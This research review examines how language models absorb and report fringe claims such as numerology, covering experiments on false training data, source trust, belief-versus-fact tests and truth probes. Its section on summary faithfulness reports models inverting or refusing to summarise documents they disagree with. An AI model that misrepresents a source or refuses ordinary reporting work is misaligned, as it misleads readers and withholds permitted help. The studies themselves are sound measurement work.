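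When the errors followed one consistent rule, the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, so the models showed no preference for truth at any size. The share fell below 50% because the wrong answers were slightly shorter, and shorter answers tend to get more probability. Krestnikov notes one exception, a separate experiment with a differently constructed false rule that required the model to store only one constant. In that experiment, the correct answer got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and more in smaller models. Nobody yet knows which properties of a false rule explain the difference.

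In the current version of the paper, from November 2026, Krestnikov withdraws three claims from the first version. One was that the preference for truth grows as the false system takes longer to describe, but this was an effect of comparing pairs. Another was that consistent errors make models favour the false answer, but this was an effect of answer length. The third was that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

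Krestnikov trained larger models on corpora in which about half of the solutions were wrong, without pairing each wrong solution with a correct one, and tested the models on new problems. These runs added errors that look irregular but that a model can learn to predict. In multiplication problems, the last digit of one number determined which of ten amounts in a fixed table the wrong answer was off by.

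| Share for the correct answer, in percent | Random errors | One consistent false rule | Predictable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million parameters | 56.8 | 50.2 | 44.7 |
| 474 million | 54.9 | 49.9 | 43.4 |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5 | 50.7 | 43.1 |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6 | 49.3 | 43.7 |

The low share in the last column could come from a shift towards the false system or from lower confidence in the correct answer. The saved results aren't enough to tell which, so the column doesn't show that the models preferred the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got 65% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the table selected.

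A model favours the more frequent account when the true one has no other advantage. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, the model did so in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors had less influence than their frequency suggests. With four random errors for every correct solution, 86-million-parameter models still gave the correct answer a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone predicts.

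The kind of error also affects which answer a user would see. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out their most probable solution, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Part of this gap may arise because random errors split probability among many wrong answers, which also distorts comparisons of pairs. No single wrong answer is then likely to outrank the correct one, so a model can answer correctly without favouring the truth.

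A model trained on contradictory accounts can retain both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training GPT-2 XL and three other models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half had a second biography that changed one fact, such as their university. They then extracted each model's provisional prediction at each layer, or stage of computation. In GPT-2 XL, certainty rose through the middle layers as it did in a copy trained without the contradictions. From layer 40 of 48 onwards, the copy became more certain, while the model trained on contradictions spread its probability to competing answers. The other three models showed the same late divergence.

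### Do rival numerologies cancel out?

Applying the arithmetic results to numerology is an inference, and Krestnikov lists subjects with competing real-world systems of knowledge as an open question. A letter-to-number table is one consistent rule, since every page that follows the modern Pythagorean system gives a letter the same value. The results give little reason to expect that training would weaken such a rule. However, the table has no correct rival, because a letter has no numerical value outside a system. The disagreement is over what the numbers reveal about people, such as whether those called Mark are introspective.

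Different numerologies contradict each other. Agrippa's table and the Pythagorean one, for example, give the letter K different values. A book usually makes clear which system it uses, and a model that recognises the system can predict the value. The contradictions then resemble the predictable errors Krestnikov studied, which gave the truth no advantage, rather than random errors, which would give it a modest one.

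Another of Krestnikov's experiments is closer to the situation of rival schools. Its corpus contained several false rules, each consistent, which were assigned to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the model favoured the correct answer in more pairs, up from 79% to 90%, but that answer's share of the probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The experiment used only the smallest model, and the measure underrates correct answers in models of that size, so the fall doesn't show that the model shifted towards false answers. But the experiment doesn't suggest that disagreement among false systems helped the correct answer either.

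Models might favour a consistent falsehood less if it led to visible failures elsewhere. Krestnikov built problems in which a false rule's results also had to pass checks in other areas of mathematics. The 86-million-parameter models then preferred the correct answer in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 51.4% without the checks. This result comes only from pairs, so it may overstate the effect. If it holds more generally, pseudo-physics should be more vulnerable than channelled doctrine, because physics texts contain measurements that contradict the sum for 137, while no text can report a failed measurement of a Thought Adjuster.

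### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also favour an account because of where it seems to come from. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this using sources with no prior reputation. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a random string, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training texts were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Others were definitions, which linked a string to a person and began with one of two meaningless tags. The definitions always fitted the answers if they began with the first tag and never did if they began with the second.

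In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, using the same two tags but no questions, so only the tag hinted at whether a definition was reliable. The model then answered questions about the new strings more accurately if their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

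During training, the model predicted the words of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had learned to reproduce the unreliable source's statements even though it used them less when answering questions. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can learn a text thoroughly while relying on it less, which is what we would want for numerology.

The source's overall reliability influenced the model even when a particular statement was wrong. In a variant where 95% of the reliable tag's definitions were true and 95% of the unreliable tag's were false, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones. If this carries over to books, the accurate parts of a mostly accurate book could make a model more likely to accept its unsupported claims. The passages that *The Urantia Book* shares with human authors might have this effect.

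Several details limit the conclusion. The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the result reversed when they combined the two stages into one. On that question, the gap between the reliable and unreliable sources may arise more because the model discounts the unreliable one than because it favours the reliable one.

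The mechanism is also uncertain. One proposal is that the tag affects the direction in which a training example changes the weights. After the first stage, a new definition with the reliable tag changed the weights in a direction more similar to that of the matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. Another proposal is that the model retrieves where it learned a fact when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. In the standard set-up, the probe could not identify which tag had introduced a string, so the model probably wasn't checking the source at that point. A model may therefore discount a source during training without being able to identify later where a claim came from.

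*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as an inference about reliability, in which the model works out which source best explains the other data. But "reliable" here means useful for predicting other training text. Numerology sites agree with one another about letter values, so each helps predict what the others contain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model by seeming to support one another.

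Some evidence suggests that source identity matters during real pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters learned faster when each document began with its web address. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a speed-up only from detailed labels, such as full addresses or fine-grained quality scores. Both studies measured learning speed and general ability, not credence in disputed claims. In standard pretraining, a model also has to infer the source from the text.

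*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that when models were fine-tuned on synthetic documents, changing how credible the documents looked had little effect on what the models learned. But models do respond to source labels in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 11 of 13 models preferred information from institutions to information from individuals.

Attributing a statement to someone else doesn't stop a model from absorbing it either. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared training on the same sentences as the model's own replies, as another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ..."), as entries in a thought record and as examples on a therapy worksheet. On untrained examples, the weakest framing still produced 51 to 61% of the effect of the model's own replies. Training changed the model's judgements by similar amounts whether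 they were about Sam, itself or a person who never appeared in the data. The sentences weren't about the occult, but the result suggests that adding "numerologists believe" to a claim may reduce its influence without removing it.

### Formal writing and good spelling

Style can serve as a clue to the source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote two conflicting biographies, in different styles, for each of 1,000 fictional people. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on both, with five wordings of each, and checked which version of each fact the model then assigned a higher probability. Krestnikov's objection about scattered errors doesn't apply to this pairwise comparison, because each fact had only one rival.

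The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of cases, and over the social media version in 60.7%. It favoured scientific reports over novels and social media by similar margins, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5% of cases. It had no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still preferred newspapers over novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't simply matching their style. In a family of models of different sizes, the larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

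Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour features that usually accompany agreement with the rest of the training data. If newspaper articles usually agree with that data and novels often don't, newspaper style becomes a sign that a statement is worth learning. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers and added neutral biographies that mostly supported one group. The model came to favour that group even on facts that no other text supported. It also learned to favour the reliable articles when they all came from a single newspaper and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, distinguished them.

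The preference for newspaper style disappeared when other biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. These were fine-tuning experiments, so they show that agreement can create such preferences but not that it did so during pretraining.

For fringe texts, presentation therefore probably matters as well as content. A pseudo-physics paper with an abstract, equations and a reference list should have an advantage over the same theory in a misspelled forum post. The formal prose of *The Urantia Book* might help it too. But a model may have learned from critical articles that fringe physics also uses the format of a scientific paper. Nobody has compared the same esoteric claim in different styles.

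### Groups of truthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group authors who write alike and tend to be right about the same things. They call such a group a persona. The model can then infer from a piece of text which persona its author belongs to, and continue the text as that group would. This would explain how a model can separate true statements from false ones although nobody labelled its training data as true or false.

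To test this idea, the researchers fine-tuned an early assistant, Alpaca, on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. Its truthfulness on the remaining questions rose from 39% to 74% as rated by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% as rated by humans. Training on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Truthfulness also improved on questions about superstitions, conspiracies, myths and similar subjects when all of those questions were excluded from training, so this is one of the few results here measured partly on fringe claims. The questions share some superficial patterns, though, and "no" is often the right answer, so part of the gain may come from learning to contradict the question.

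Joshi and colleagues tested where such a persona could come from by training a small model on arithmetic equations by several simulated authors, each identified by a label at the start of the equation. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, two authors were nearly always right about all four symbols and a third was nearly always wrong. Four new authors then appeared in the data with only three of the symbols, and the researchers tested the model's predictions for how they would use the fourth. The model predicted that authors who had been right about the first three symbols would be right about the fourth, and that those who had been wrong would be wrong again.

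In the other version, each of the three original authors was right about two symbols and wrong about two. The correct use of every symbol still appeared in the data, but no group of authors was consistently truthful. The model now predicted that the most truthful new author would get the fourth symbol wrong, because the most similar original author had. For the model to favour the truth, the true statements also had to come from a recognisable group of people.

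In the version with a truthful group, the model apparently computed both the true and the false answer before choosing one. Linear probes recovered each answer with at least 79% accuracy, whichever kind of author the equation named, but recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can therefore make a model more truthful just by changing which answer it selects.

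A model should be able to recognise numerologists as a group by their vocabulary. It is less clear whether it would learn to treat the group as untruthful, because many numerologists are right about ordinary matters such as dates and recipes, and scientists who are reliable elsewhere rarely write about the meaning of the number 7. A retired engineer who writes accurately about bridges and then proposes a new theory of gravity would be even harder to classify. The arithmetic results suggest that the model would treat the new theory as reliable, based on the engineer's accurate writing about bridges, if it found no closer match.

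### Truth and plausibility during pretraining

Even a model that has learned to recognise truth may not use that ability consistently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. In one test, they gave each checkpoint a list of claims that were easy to judge, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each marked true or false. The checkpoint then had to judge either a surprising truth, such as that Mercury's day is longer than its year, or a common misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles.

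The obvious examples fit two rules equally well. A model could answer "true" when a claim is true or when it sounds true. Successive checkpoints switched between these rules, and the other tests showed similar swings. In one, the answers to the example sums formed the sequence 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

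These swings seem to be more than measurement noise, because the same checkpoints performed steadily on ordinary benchmarks and one further training step hardly changed their answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data influence which one prevails. In a small trial with the test of sums, they selected pretraining data that favoured one of the two, and the answers settled in the intended direction. Larger models followed the general rule more often but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

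The test shows which rule a model learns from examples, so it doesn't directly measure how much credence the model gives a claim. The tested models had also only been pretrained, and post-training could make the finished assistant steadier. For many fringe claims, the two rules give the same answer. The doctrine of Thought Adjusters, for example, sounds false to most people and lacks any support. The rules would give different answers for pseudo-physics in polished technical language, which can sound true, and for accurate sentences in a channelled book, which can sound false because of the sentences around them.

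## Do models' answers keep reporting a tradition apart from endorsing it?

When a user asks about numerology, an assistant can describe what numerologists teach, endorse it or argue against it, and these answers often differ by only a few words. Two recent benchmarks on a real form of fortune-telling measure only how well models apply its rules. The evidence on whether models confuse what someone believes with what is true comes from trivia, mathematics and health claims.

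### One birth date, four statements

Suppose a user born on 15 March 1987 asks for their "life path number". Numerologists add the digits of the date, 1 + 5 + 0 + 3 + 1 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34, and then 3 + 4 = 7. The answer could contain any of these statements:

| Kind of statement | Example | What decides whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The digits reduce to 7. | Addition |
| Report | Numerologists call sevens introspective. | Numerology books |
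| Endorsement | You are introspective because you are a seven. | Evidence about people |
| Unrequested correction | Birth dates don't determine personality. | Evidence about people |

The arithmetic is correct whatever one thinks of numerology. Reducing the day, month and year separately gives the same result (6 + 3 + 7 = 16, then 7), because adding up a number's digits doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9. Many numerologists leave 11, 22 and 33 unreduced, so the method can change the result for some dates. Mentioning this exception makes a model's answer more accurate about the tradition but isn't evidence that the model endorses it.

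The endorsement claims both that the user is introspective and that their number is the reason. The first claim may well be true, since many people are introspective, but nothing supports the second. Advice can also endorse the tradition implicitly. "As a seven, you should work alone" makes sense only if the number affects character.

The sentence "Sevens are introspective" can be a report or an endorsement depending on the question, so an evaluator has to read the question as well as the answer. If the user asked what 7 means in numerology, the sentence reports the tradition. If the user asked why parties tire them out, it endorses the tradition by offering their birth date as an explanation.

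A model can add a correction to its report of a tradition, or give the correction instead. A user who asks for their life path number and gets only a paragraph about the lack of evidence for numerology hasn't received an answer, even if the paragraph is accurate.

### Skill at reading birth charts

BaZi ("eight characters") is a Chinese system that converts the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth into a chart of eight symbols. Practitioners infer the person's character and fortune from how the symbols interact.

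*BaziQA-Benchmark* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions from the Global Fortune-teller Competition, 2021 to 2025. Experienced practitioners wrote the questions, and the organisers supplied the answer key. Each year's contest had five questions about each of eight people, on subjects such as marriage, health and career. The models received a finished chart, so they didn't have to work it out from the birth date. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. DeepSeek-Chat-V3 scored highest, at 36.7%. Gemini-3-Pro scored lowest, at 32.1%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash was next lowest, at 32.4%.

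Chen and Liu report that every model beat chance with a p-value below one in ten million, but 200 questions can't provide such strong evidence at these scores. Guessing would give 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. Gemini's score corresponds to about 64 correct answers, which a guesser would reach about once in a hundred attempts. The published test probably counted repeated runs of the same question as separate questions. The models most likely did beat chance, but by a modest margin.

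Such a score could have several causes. The models may have learned BaZi's rules and applied them as the organisers did. They could also have used general knowledge, because a chart indicates when a person was born and some life events are more common than others. Some questions from earlier contests may have been in the training data. If the answer key records what happened to real people, a score above chance would also be compatible with BaZi working, but the experiment can't distinguish that from the other explanations. Asking the same questions with another person's chart would be a simple control. If the scores stayed the same, the models weren't getting their answers from the chart.

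Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, built a larger benchmark from classical texts and teaching manuals. They started with 3,000 four-option questions, half about the rules and half about particular charts. They then removed 508 questions, nearly all of which every tested model had answered correctly, so the remaining 2,492 were harder on average. Six systems from Chinese developers, including Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, scored between 63.2% and 75.6%.

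These scores aren't comparable with those on the competition questions, because the answer key comes from a different source. A DeepSeek model helped to extract the rules, write the questions and check the answers, and Li and Huang document no comprehensive expert review. Two of the six systems tested were also DeepSeek models. A high score means that a system agrees with a language model's reading of the manuals. Li and Huang state that it doesn't show that BaZi predicts anything.

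All six models knew the rules better than they could apply them, scoring 71 to 86% on questions about rules and 52 to 62% on questions about charts. Some chart questions were about what the rules imply, and others were about events the source recorded in the person's life. Every model scored lower on the recorded events, by 8.5 to 16.6 percentage points. This gap is consistent with rules that can be learned but don't determine people's lives, though the two groups of questions also differed in subject. Even a high score on recorded events would be little evidence for the theory, because the author of a manual can choose examples that fit it.

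Neither benchmark included a question about whether BaZi works. Someone who thinks BaZi is nonsense could study the manuals and score 86% on the rules, and so could a model that gives BaZi's predictions almost no credence. Likewise, a model could answer "introspective" when asked what numerologists say about 7 without believing numerology.

### Acknowledging a false belief

The opposite confusion is to treat a question about someone's belief as a question about the world. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models for this in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, using KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o got 98.2% right when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1,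 which reasons at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

In Stanford University's interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what fraction the user believes is in use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering 10%.

The press release for the study, which the science news site Scimex carried under the title *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, compares models from before and after the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The older ones were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the newer ones 34.3%. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", falsehood reduced accuracy by 15.5% in older models and by only 1.6% in newer ones. (Scimex's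 own introduction to the release confuses the two tasks as well. It tells readers that the models failed to correct false beliefs, when in fact they corrected them instead of acknowledging them.)

"Numerologists believe that sevens are introspective" attributes a belief to other people, so the result for Mary is the closer match. If that result carries over, newer models should seldom deny that numerologists hold this belief. They are more likely to deny that a user holds a belief when the user says "I believe my birth date made me introspective." But KaBLE's statements are all clearly true or false, which excludes untestable doctrines such as the Thought Adjuster. Its belief questions also state the belief in the prompt, whereas a model describing numerology has to recall what numerologists teach.

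### How the wording changes the answer

Two studies from 2026 varied the wording used to express a belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated KaBLE's first-person task with 18 expressions. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. With "I believe", the models confirmed true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the difference was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models instead did 14 points better when the claim was false.

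The reversal helps explain the error. A model that checks whether X is true, instead of whether the user doubts it, will object when the user doubts something true and agree when the user doubts something false. Nguyen and Salim had another model classify a sample of the written reasoning, and 43% of it was mainly fact-checking. On false claims, answers that followed fact-checking were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

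That is only a correlation, since some prompts that encourage fact-checking could also be harder for other reasons. The researchers therefore added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the claim was false, averaged over the ten models.

| How the user expresses the belief | No instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
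|---|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Adding one instruction removed much of the error, so the models could largely do the task but often answered a different question. This confusion was worse when users said they were certain. When users professed up to 80% confidence in a false claim, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time, but at 100% confidence their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points. Models may therefore be least likely to acknowledge the beliefs of committed believers.

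In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) studied whether the wording of a false statement affects how readily a model accepts it. They replaced the correct answer in each of 3,462 facts with a wrong one and worded each false statement in 19 ways. For example, a model read that London is the capital of France, then answered whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. The model counted as accepting the statement only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. The analysis covered 16 versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and used only facts that the model already knew.

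Statements of someone's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive, while appeals to authority, formal language, commands and the tone people use with children were among the most. If this extends to numerology, "my aunt believes that sevens are introspective" should influence a model less than the same claim attributed to a handbook. Presenting a claim as someone's belief seems to weaken its influence more reliably in a prompt than in training, where models absorbed beliefs even from sentences presented as another person's thoughts.

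However, a model can accept a statement in this test without believing it. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive forms. A model that then answers "yes" when asked whether London is the capital may only be doing what the user asked, just as a model can work out what a birth chart implies without believing in astrology. The yes-or-no format doesn't show whether a model has changed its mind or is reasoning from the supposition.

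### Reports that change the source

A model can also misreport a text because it disagrees with the text's claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one contains a claim that models accept and the other contains a conflicting claim. The model summarises each document in one sentence, and a second model judges whether the summary is faithful.

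The judge sorts summaries into eight types. None of the documents concerned numerology, but the types are easy to illustrate with an invented one, which reports that a study confirmed that sevens are more introspective than other people:

| What the summary does | Invented example | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the claim | The study confirmed that sevens are more introspective. | Yes |
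| Adds a separate disclaimer | The same sentence, then a note that other evidence contradicts it | Yes |
| Hedges | The study claims that sevens are more introspective. | No |
| Labels | The study falsely concluded that sevens are more introspective. | No |
| Appends a correction | The study confirmed it. However, birth dates don't affect character. | No |
| Recasts the document | In this thought experiment, sevens are more introspective. | No |
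| Refuses | The model declines to summarise the document. | No |
| Inverts | The study confirmed that sevens are no more introspective than others. | No |

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 model versions from eight families. All were less faithful to claims they disagreed with than to claims they agreed with, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, had the largest gap. It was faithful to 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Within a family, larger models generally had larger gaps.

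Models with the same faithfulness score can fail in very different ways. On documents with safety-related claims, such as health misinformation, Claude's failures were mostly refusals. It refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents and inverted the meaning of only 1.3%, whereas one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, inverted 46.9%. A refusal is an inconvenience, but an inverted summary gives readers the opposite of what the author wrote.

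The strict definition of faithfulness counts replacing "confirmed" with "claims", or adding "according to the document", as unfaithful hedging. Yet an answer about a fringe subject such as numerology should make clear that its statements come from numerologists. The definition also accepts a separate disclaimer but rejects an appended correction, though the two differ little, since readers can tell from either one that the model disagrees. For keeping reports apart from endorsements, inversion is the serious failure, and the overall gap overstates the problem.

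Another test used 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly to summarize the posts, seven models were unfaithful to 37 to 46% of them. The main fault was hedging, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim. Some of the hedges may have been attributions that a careful reporter would add.

The models altered claims mainly on questions where their own answers were confident. On historical, moral and political claims, and on open scientific questions, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time under the direct instruction. This suggests that models would alter the claims of a paper that derives the fine-structure constant from powers of π more often than those of a doctrine that no measurement could contradict. This prediction is untested, and a model might be just as confident that the doctrine is false.

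Reasoning before answering made several large models less faithful. When Claude reasoned first, only 10.3% of its summaries of disagreeable documents were faithful, and it often treated the document as satire or a thought experiment. It also treated true claims as doubtful, and its faithfulness to agreeable documents fell to 42.4%. A model could treat an accurate passage in a channelled book the same way if the passage sounds odd enough.

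Much of this behaviour comes from post-training. The Tulu model was faithful to 90.9% of the safety-related documents after training on example answers, but to 36.3% after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the pairs penalise a model for passing on a harmful claim even when its task is to report that claim. In a separate run with a smaller model, they rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries were preferred, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

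Telling models to report only what the document states helped most of the fifteen but made five less faithful. Without that instruction, Gemma-3 12B often gave an accurate summary followed by a disclaimer. When it was told not to add any judgement of its own, its faithfulness on documents about social bias fell by 26.3 points. For an esoteric text, it would probably work better to ask the model for the text's claims first and allow a clearly separate comment.

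### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published guidelines that bear on how an assistant should handle the birth date. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Answering within a framework doesn't count as lying if the context makes the framework clear. Anthropic's example is explaining what a religious teaching means to its believers, so Claude can likewise tell a user what numerologists say about sevens without adding that it disagrees.

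Anthropic also rules out white lies, so Claude shouldn't tell a hopeful user that their number explains their character. Under the constitution, Claude should be reticent mainly where informed people disagree about values or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally state the facts plainly. That includes answering a direct question about whether birth dates determine personality, while reticence is appropriate on whether God exists.

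OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection explains how the model should use the conversation and other context to understand what a user wants.

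In the birth date example, faithfulness to intent favours giving the reading the user asked for, while honesty rules out presenting it as fact. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against following instructions only literally and against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model can raise information or consequences that the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model could therefore point out that a life path number is a poor reason to resign from a job, and still help write the resignation letter.

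Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's guidelines as rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character. For numerology, the two lead to much the same answer. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out a month after Anthropic's constitution and still had the largest gap in the summarisation test. Claude's refusals in that test mostly concerned safety-related claims, though, and may reflect a concern about harm.

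### When to add a correction

The case for answering within a tradition's own terms is that this is what the user asked for. Someone who asks what life path 7 means may be a novelist, a sociologist, a sceptic or a believer who has heard the objections. Most of them already know that scientists reject numerology, so they learn nothing new from a correction, and they can ask for the model's opinion if they want it. The results on stated beliefs also suggest that a model is more likely to get the original question wrong if it starts checking facts.

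This argument depends on the user recognising that the answer only reports what a tradition says, and some won't. A child or a newly bereaved person may take a fluent, unhedged answer as the assistant's own judgement. And if someone pastes "Sevens are introspective" into a blog post, its readers won't see the question that made it a report. These are reasons to correct every time, and a correction takes only a sentence.

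A rule that models must always add a correction works poorly for claims that nobody can test. Saying "this is false" about the Thought Adjuster overstates what anyone knows, and "there is no evidence for this" applies equally to many doctrines of large religions. A model that adds this remark for numerology but not for the Trinity treats traditions differently according to their social standing. Adding it to every answer will irritate many people who asked a simple question about their own faith, and users may learn to skip it even where it matters.

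Correcting when health or money is at stake avoids most of these problems. The reasoning resembles any other decision under uncertainty. Let q be the probability that the user will act on the claim, e the probability that a correction would stop them, L the loss if they go ahead, and c the cost of an unwanted remark. A correction is worthwhile when

q × e × L > c

Suppose the remark annoys the user as much as losing $1 would, and changes their mind one time in five. If a casual reader has a 5% chance of buying a $10 "lucky seven" bracelet, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 = $0.10, so the remark isn't worth making. If a user has a 30% chance of losing $2,000 by choosing an investment for its numerological value, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $120. These numbers are invented, but such cases differ so much that rough estimates are usually enough.

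This rule works only if the model detects the stakes. A user who asks whether 7 is compatible with 4 may be reading a magazine or deciding whether to leave a marriage. Small effects can also build up over months of daily readings, even if no single reading looks dangerous. When the purpose is unclear and the possible loss is large, the reply can include a question about what the user plans to do with the answer.

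The best default is for a model to answer within the tradition and name it, and to correct the claim when someone could be harmed by acting on it. "In numerology, 7 stands for introspection" is only two words longer than the unattributed version, stays accurate when copied elsewhere, and avoids lecturing the user. If the user then asks whether someone whose number is 7 should stop taking an antidepressant and rely on meditation, the model should say plainly that a birth date has no bearing on that decision and that stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Attribution may not be enough for every reader. The studies described here tested how models respond to attributed claims, but none tested whether people who read "in numerology" think the assistant agrees.

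## Do a model's internal states separate "true" from "true in the tradition"?

A model that writes "Sevens are introspective" may be reporting numerological tradition or endorsing it, so its answers alone may not show whether it distinguishes the two. Researchers can also examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. From these they can usually tell whether a simple statement is true, but statements that are true only within a novel produce a similar signal. None of the experiments below compares facts about the world with accurate statements of numerological doctrine, so most of the evidence comes from fiction, outdated science and invented words. Two experiments did include fringe claims, one about chakras and one about lucky numbers.

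### How a truth probe works

As a model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, each list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. To train one, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, records the model's activations at one layer, and adjusts the probe's weights until true statements score high and false ones low. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

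The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects, because a probe trained only on cities may have learned something specific to cities. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but that information may not be truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on answers to yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After they told the model, Gemma 3 27B, that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers, the probe scored false answers to new questions as factual. It had apparently learned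 to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about any probe trained only where the model complies with its instructions, since such training can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. In a prompt about numerology, a probe with this flaw could give "7 stands for introspection" a high score just because it is the expected reply.

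A probe can also detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. They then check whether the model's answers change.

### Why a model would keep track of truth

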